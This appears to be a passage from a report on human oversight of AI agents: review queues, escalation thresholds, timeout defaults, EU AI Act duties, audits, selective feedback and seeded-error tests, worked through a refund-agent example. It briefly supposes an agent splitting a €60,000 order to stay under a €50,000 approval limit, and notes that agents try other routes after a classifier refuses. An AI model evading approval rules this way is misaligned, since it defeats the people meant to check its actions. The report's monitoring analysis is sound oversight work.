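The cap guarantees that reviewers never work more than *K* hours, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. The refund team can supply six hours of review every hour, while 120 escalations an hour need ten. With a cap, each review could still take five minutes, but the backlog would grow by four hours of work every hour. The institution therefore also has to limit how much work enters the queue.

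In Naito's scheme, software estimates how much work each submission will cause by counting features such as pages, claims and references, without judging whether the submission is any good. People who submit too many, or whose submissions are unusually demanding, face an extra step that takes time. In Naito's example, they prove their identity and wait at an office for two hours or more per submission. Naito does not recommend this version as it stands, because it would be hardest on people with disabilities and those in remote areas or poor countries. Such a wait would also be a poor way to treat customers who are owed a refund, though a limit on duplicate claims could work.

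Naito argues that hiring only postpones overload if submissions grow at a compound rate and the review team does not. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, and eleven refund reviewers would be enough for only about four months. For a company with steady demand, however, hiring can be a lasting solution.

In Naito's 100,000 simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. Nobody has tried the design, so these figures depend on assumptions about how well it would work. If submitters learned to get around the scoring within about six years, the design would delay overload longer than hiring alone in fewer than half of the simulations. Even with the design in place, about half of all demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the median simulation, so the institution would still have to decide whose work to delay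 or turn away.

### When nobody answers in time

Whatever limit a company sets, some cases may go unanswered. Besanson's SARC proposal of May 2026 addresses this by giving every escalation rule a reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo the action without mounting costs. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than the window, the answer will come too late to be useful. The company then has to add reviewers, escalate earlier, forbid the action or treat unanswered requests as refused.

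Escalating earlier helps only if the agent asks about the same cases sooner, not about more cases.

Besanson also suggests making agents aware of the rules so that they propose fewer actions that need approval. When the queue is full, this can help more than hiring. If the refund agent could halve its 120 escalations an hour, six reviewers would be enough. But an agent might instead learn to evade the rule, for instance by splitting a €60,000 order in two to stay below a €50,000 limit.

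The reversibility window fits non-blocking escalations best, because the action has already happened and someone may need to undo it. In a blocking escalation there is nothing to undo yet, so the deadline depends on how long the action can wait before it loses its value. Besanson's purchasing example uses a limit of 600 seconds for a blocking escalation, but the organisation chooses that figure. A company should therefore work out which deadline applies before it sets a timeout.

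The average wait can also be a misleading test. The next table shows what would happen if the refund company refused every escalated request that no reviewer opened within ten minutes. It otherwise uses the assumptions of Erlang C.

| Escalation rate | Average wait without a time limit | Requests refused unread | Refusals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 minutes | 1.4% | 0.9 |
| 11.5% | 17.7 minutes | 5% | 3.2 |
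| 20% | Grows without limit | 40% | 48 |

At 11.5%, the average wait without a time limit is longer than ten minutes, so escalation would fail Besanson's test. With a limit, only about 5% of requests would expire, because each refusal shortens the wait for the cases behind it. The share that expires is a better measure of whether escalation works.

Refusal is the cheaper default only if

*p* × cost of a wrong action > (1 − *p*) × cost of refusing a right one,

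where *p* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong. A large purchase order often meets this condition, since someone can usually resubmit it the next day, while a mistaken order may commit the company to goods it doesn't need.

Refund requests that reviewers can't reach usually should not be refused by default. Suppose the refund team reviews the riskiest cases first, leaving 48 requests unreviewed each hour. The agent has proposed paying all of them, and each proposal has about a 5% chance of being wrong. Refusing them would wrongly deny about 46 customers an hour, while paying them would cause about 2.4 errors. Refusal would be better only if a wrongly paid refund cost more than 19 times as much as a wrongly refused one. If the company counted these refusals as unreviewed decisions, its error rate would be about 9%.

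In some cases, doing nothing is dangerous. Besanson's examples for critical infrastructure include escalating any action that affects backup capacity. Under that rule, an agent that proposed starting a reserve pump during a flood could be refused because the operators were too busy with the flood to review the request. Similarly, refusing a robotaxi permission to cross a dark junction leaves it standing in the road.

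The effect of refusing an action when no reviewer answers can also depend on what the agent proposed. Besanson recommends escalating decisions to deny someone an essential service. If an agent proposes to stop a person's benefits, refusing the action keeps the payments going. But if it proposes to reject a new application, refusing the action leaves the applicant with neither a payment nor a decision.

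The default therefore has to specify what happens to the person or equipment involved, as well as whether the agent may proceed. It can be a temporary measure. The refund company could pay small claims automatically and hold large ones, and a robotaxi could pull over if there is a safe place to stop.

### What the law requires

Under the current wording of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to override the system's output and stop it "in a safe state", which suggests that halting is not enough where halting is dangerous. Besanson argues that letting unanswered actions proceed is the opposite of what Article 14 requires, though the text is less specific than that.

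Article 14 sets no staffing ratio, response time or maximum queue. Its only headcount rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overloaded team might lack that support, but the article sets no minimum number of reviewers.

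These duties do not apply yet. Under the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

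More detail may follow, because the amendments direct the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles. Technical standards could also help companies show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that one such standard, on quality management, has been published and that the others are still in development.

Some regulators have set response times for particular industries. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require driverless-car companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials order cars out of an emergency area, the companies must direct them to leave within two minutes. These limits don't cover the cars' own requests for help, so a company could meet them and still leave its cars waiting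 for a remote assistant.

China's rules on the ratio of remote operators to robotaxis regulate staffing more directly. U.S. Bank was penalized partly for limiting its alerts to the number its staff could review.

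## How can a deployer tell whether the threshold is still right?

A threshold can stop being right even if nobody changes it, because customers start asking for different things, a software update shifts the risk scores, or reviewers begin to hurry. The escalation rate is the easiest figure to watch, but on its own it doesn't show which of these has happened.

### Reading the escalation rate

Suppose the refund agent's escalation rate falls from 10% to 8%. Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. With 4,800 independent requests in an eight-hour day, a true rate of 10% would usually give a daily rate between 9.1% and 10.9%. The agent may have improved, or customers may be sending easier requests. But the agent may also have become overconfident and started giving doubtful requests low scores, or someone may have raised the threshold.

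These explanations imply very different numbers of unreviewed errors. If the agent now makes half as many errors at every level of risk, a threshold of 0.10 would produce exactly this fall, and about 3.6 errors an hour would go out unreviewed. If the agent is no better and just escalates less, the figure is 7.1. The override rate, the share of escalated decisions that reviewers change, helps distinguish the two cases. About 15% of escalated decisions would be wrong in the first case and 30% in the second, compared with 26% before the change.

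An overconfident AI and a raised threshold can look the same to reviewers, because both remove the least risky cases from the queue. To tell them apart, the company needs a log of threshold changes and a record of past scores.

| Escalation rate | Other signals | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Override rate and complaints fall, review time is steady | The agent has improved or requests are easier |
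| Falls | Override rate rises, complaints rise later | The agent is overconfident or someone raised the threshold |
| Steady | Override rate and review time both fall | Reviewers are skimming, or the agent has improved |
| Steady | Review time, timeouts and the age of the oldest case rise | Cases are harder to review |
| Steady | Timeouts and the age of the oldest case rise, review time is steady | Fewer reviewers are working |
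| Steady | Only complaints rise | The agent is confidently wrong about cases it settles alone |
| Rises | Override rate falls, the oldest case gets older | The agent is too cautious, or someone lowered the threshold |
| Rises | Override rate and complaints rise | The agent has become less reliable |

The age of the oldest unreviewed case is a better warning sign than the average wait of finished cases, because that average leaves out the cases still waiting. If reviewers take the riskiest cases first, a less risky one can wait for days while the average stays low.

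Complaints reveal only some kinds of error. Customers will probably complain if the agent refuses a valid claim, but probably not if it pays them by mistake.

### Errors in cases that nobody reviews

Most of these signals come from cases that reached a person. The correct answer becomes known only for those cases, a problem called selective feedback. The company soon learns whether the agent was wrong about a request scored 0.4, but may never find out about one scored 0.02. If the agent starts paying a new kind of false claim and scores every one at 0.02, the reviewers' records will look the same as before.

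In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that past records alone can't show whether the threshold is still right. Two companies could have identical requests, scores and review results so far, while the system's latest unreviewed decisions are all right at one and all wrong at the other. Neither company could tell from its records which one it is. Any guarantee about the current error rate therefore needs an assumption about how much could have changed since the last checks.

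Estimating the missing errors from similar cases that people did review can also mislead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers, such as judges, whose choices determine which outcomes become known and who may act on information that isn't in the records. Refund staff who pick out suspicious claims by hand would create the same problem, because the claims they skip may differ from the ones they review in ways nobody recorded.

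### Learning from reviews without cutting them off

Selective feedback is a particular problem when a system uses reviews to learn which of its scores to trust. Suppose the refund agent is wrong about 20% of requests in a certain band of scores, but reviewers find no errors in the first five they see. This happens about one time in three. The error rate estimated directly from those reviews is zero, so the agent stops escalating the whole band. Reviewers see no more requests from it, so the estimate never changes. With 24 such requests an hour, the agent makes nearly five undetected errors an hour.

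Saketos and colleagues designed a method, KL-PBD, to prevent this. It sorts a language model's answers into *K* confidence levels and assumes the worst plausible accuracy for each level until reviews rule it out. If reviewers have checked *N* answers at one level and found a share *h* of them correct, the method uses the lowest accuracy *q* for which

*N* × kl(*h*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*.

*T* is the total number of rounds, with at most one question in each. The relative entropy, kl, measures how badly a true accuracy of *q* would explain an observed accuracy of *h*. Before any reviews, the assumed accuracy is zero. With 100,000 questions in total, 19 correct answers out of 20 raise the assumed accuracy only to about 40%. At the same 95% success rate, 200 reviews raise it to 83% and 2,000 reviews to 92%.

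The method then uses these cautious figures in the rule that would be optimal if reliability were known, which includes a shadow price for reviewers' time. Uncertainty favors escalation, but a long queue can still outweigh it. Caution can even make the method escalate too little, because reviewers' time seems more valuable than it is when every level looks unreliable.

Saketos and colleagues measure regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that knows every level's accuracy from the start. If γ is the smallest nonzero gap between a level's accuracy and the cut-off, and it does not shrink as *T* grows, regret is at most of the order

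*K* log *T* / γ.

Without any assumption about the gap, regret is at most on the order of √(*KT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a hundred times as many questions, total regret would grow about tenfold, so the average regret per question would fall to about a tenth. The paper also proves that no method can do substantially better in general.

In one experiment, a small open model answered medical exam questions, and each wrong answer counted as one unit of loss. The next table compares KL-PBD with a version that uses the plain estimate.

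| Questions | Regret with the plain estimate | Regret with KL-PBD |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 234 | 52 |
| 50,000 | 1,181 | 84 |
| 200,000 | 4,718 | 115 |

The plain estimate never corrects its early mistakes, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. Its regret also depends heavily on luck, ranging from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs with another small model on mathematics problems. The runs that escalated least tended to have the most regret.

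KL-PBD can miss a drop in the model's accuracy because it assumes that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once a level has passed the test, the method sends few or no further answers at that level for review. It also gathers less evidence about better models. Halfway through one run on school mathematics, it had 9,901 reviewed answers from a weaker model and 2,649 from a stronger one.

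Lykouris and Weng found that assuming the worst isn't enough when software also decides what happens to the posts that nobody reviews. In their example, a platform receives text posts and videos. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long, so reviewing one prevents more harm. The text queue is always longer than the video queue, and reviewers always take posts from the longer one, so they almost certainly never see a video. The software therefore gets no evidence about videos and leaves them all online.

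A single review would prevent little harm, but a few would teach the software to remove videos. Lykouris and Weng's solution is a separate queue that holds at most one post. If the software can't yet tell whether posts of a certain type are harmful on average, it puts one in this queue, and reviewers take it before anything else. The number of such posts grows only with the logarithm of time. If ℓ is the longest time a post stays in circulation and *K* is now the number of post types, the system's average regret is at most of the order

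√(*K*ℓ) + *K*ℓ / √*T*,

again ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term reflects the cost of learning and fades over time.

This problem does not arise in Saketos and colleagues' model, where the language model's answers are fixed and the only thing the system learns from reviews is when to escalate. The two regret figures also use different benchmarks. Lykouris and Weng's benchmark assumes that reviews happen immediately, while Saketos and colleagues' has the same review queue as the system.

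### Random audits and their price

The most dependable remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases that the system settled alone. The number of audits depends on the change a company wants to detect. For a rise in the error rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the usual approximation is

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The constants give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 1% to 2%, *n* is about 800. Reviewing that many at five minutes each would take the refund company about 66 hours and cost about €2,400. If an error costs €50, the additional 5.4 errors an hour would cost the same amount within nine hours.

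Time is the greater difficulty. The team has room for fewer than 12 extra cases an hour, and audits lengthen the queue for customers.

| Audits per hour | Working days to reach 800 | Average wait for escalated cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.9 minutes |
| 3 | 33 | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 17 | 7.8 minutes |

These waits apply when audits join the same queue as escalated cases. The company could avoid most of the extra waiting by choosing the sample at random throughout the day but checking it when reviewers are free. Lykouris and Weng criticise setting aside a fixed share of staff to label posts, because that wastes capacity when demand varies.

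Large changes in the error rate are much easier to detect. It would take only about 75 audits to detect a jump from 1% to 5%. But an agent that makes fewer errors is harder to check, since detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 8,000 audits.

A company can learn more from each audit by checking risky requests at a higher rate, as long as it weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the refund company audits 24 requests a day. It picks eight of the 480 that scored closest to the threshold and 16 of the other 3,840. Each error found in the riskier group then counts as 60 errors, and each one in the safer group counts as 240. A single error in the safer group can therefore change a day's estimate a lot, so the company should combine several weeks of audits.

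*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of weighting in a system that looks for low-quality images. The system receives items that simpler software could not decide on, passes some and escalates the rest. People audit a sample of the passed items, and Pinterest records each item's chance of being selected. Gao and colleagues limit very large weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it.

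They also tested what happens when a model learns from selectively reviewed cases. They retrained it on different selections of past items and measured the share of low-quality items it would miss if it passed half of all items. It missed 16% after training on a representative random selection and 72% after training on its own recorded errors, because those errors were not representative of the items it would face.

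### How long audit results stay useful

An audit measures past performance. In fraud detection, the true outcome may take weeks to emerge, and by then fraudsters may have changed tactics. Deng adds an allowance for age and lets software act alone only if

upper estimate of the error rate + *D* × average age of the audits ≤ permitted error rate,

where *D* is the fastest rise in the error rate that the company considers possible. The company has to choose *D* in advance, because the scores can't reveal it.

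In one example, 6,643 audits of online payments found 85 errors, an observed error rate of 1.3%. The upper estimate was 1.9%, just below the 2% limit, but the audits were 15 days old on average. If the company thought the error rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, it could no longer rely on those audits for that threshold. Across the test period, the software could settle 84% of payments with no allowance for a rising error rate, 71% with an allowance of 0.01 points a day, and 5% with 0.05.

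More auditing does not always mean more work for people. Deng simulated audits on the same payments, with results arriving after three days.

| Share of payments selected for audit | Share of payments that people check in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

If the company runs too few audits, it can't show that the software is safe and people keep handling more payments, but too many audits take up reviewers' time. The best audit rate was 20% on two other datasets when results arrived immediately. The refund team could not copy either rate, because auditing even 10% of the requests the agent settles alone would add 54 cases an hour to the 60 the team already reviews.

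Frequent testing creates another problem, because a lucky sample may eventually make an unsafe system look safe. Deng divides the permitted chance of this mistake among all future tests, giving 61% of it to the first period, 15% to the second, 7% to the third, and so on, so later tests need stronger evidence.

Software can also monitor the scores with almost no effort. If the share of requests that score above 0.3 doubles overnight, someone should find out why. But the agent can also start making more mistakes at the same scores, the kind of drift Wang and Rachev model. The pattern of scores then stays the same, so the deployer can detect the change only by checking cases.

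### Sampling just below the threshold

Random audits measure the overall error rate among unreviewed cases. To decide whether to move the threshold, a company also needs to know how often the system is wrong about the cases it almost escalated. Banks can learn this through below-threshold testing. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank had investigators review a sample of alerts just below its limits to find out whether the limits should be lower.

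For the refund agent, the nine requests an hour just below the threshold each have an 8% chance of error. Detecting a rise to 16% would take about 90 reviews, or seven and a half hours of staff time. A general audit would take far longer because errors are more common among these requests than among the rest. If an error costs €200, reviewing one of these requests saves €16 on average at an 8% error rate and €32 at 16%. To decide whether to move the threshold, the company can compare that saving with the cost of the review and the delay it causes.

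This sampling misses mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. The 480 requests an hour that look safest account for 2.4 of the 5.7 unreviewed errors, and a new fault could add many more without affecting the requests near the threshold. A company therefore also needs to audit some requests from the whole range of scores.

The results also have to reach someone who can act on them. U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more investigations. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they exposed a continuing problem. To guard against this, the refund company could decide beforehand what error rate would lead it to lower the threshold or hire more reviewers, and have someone outside the refund department report the results.

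### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

The override rate and the audits are reliable only if the people doing the checking are careful. If the share of escalated decisions that refund reviewers change falls from 24% to 12%, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the cases. The company can help find out which by placing known bad cases, called seeded errors, in the review queue and checking whether reviewers catch them.

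Airports have long done this by projecting images of weapons and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took over four years. The screeners' scores predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that people tried to carry through security. This is good evidence that seeded errors measure actual performance, even though the projected images do not always look realistic.

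Each screener needed about 100 tests for a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences in skill. That held only if the tests were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% on average. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. By the formula they use, a screener would need about 170 tests to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

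The airport aimed to project an image into 2.9% of bags. If the refund company seeded errors at a similar rate, it would add about 1.8 cases an hour, and each reviewer would need around eight weeks to see 100 of them. The company could measure the whole team's catch rate sooner, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would still take about 250 seeded cases, or three and a half weeks.

Seeded refunds should resemble the agent's real mistakes and vary over time, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests. The software must also block the payment if a reviewer approves a seeded refund. These tests measure only the reviewers, so they can't detect errors that the agent never escalates.

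### What companies publish

Few deployers publish enough for outsiders to tell whether their thresholds work. Needless refusals alone could explain the refusals in about 10% of Gusto's Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic calls "evidence the classifier is doing real work". At the 0.4% rate of needless blocks in Anthropic's own tests, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions each would include a refusal even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

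The Gusto figure is also not an escalation rate, because the agent usually responds to a refusal by trying another route. Anthropic's account includes a closer figure from an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a prototype that approved a coding agent's routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person.

Nuro has not been as open about its cars. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies answered some other questions. Waymo, for example, disclosed that half of its remote assistants work overseas and that signals between them and the cars take 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for assistants in the United States.

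The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that the public needs the missing figure to judge how autonomous the cars are. Requests per mile would show this better than Waymo's staffing ratio does. Hourly figures would also show how close the assistants come to being overwhelmed.

But as with the staffing ratio, a low rate could also come from cars that don't notice their mistakes. The rate also wouldn't show whether people give good answers. US accident investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Companies may also count requests differently, for example by including or excluding those that a car resolves before anyone replies.

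Publishing the escalation rate alone could do harm. If customers and regulators treat a low rate as proof of quality, the quickest way for a company to look better is to raise its threshold. It would have less to gain from this if it also had to publish the share of requests that timed out and the error rate from random audits of unreviewed cases.

Pinterest comes closest among these examples. Gao and colleagues report that its current system passes 42% of incoming items without human review, compared with 20% for the previous system, and misses an estimated 13% of low-quality items, slightly fewer than before. They do not report how common low-quality items are, so we can't calculate what share of the unreviewed items are low-quality. That share would be about 3% if 10% of all incoming items were low-quality, and about 9% if 30% were.
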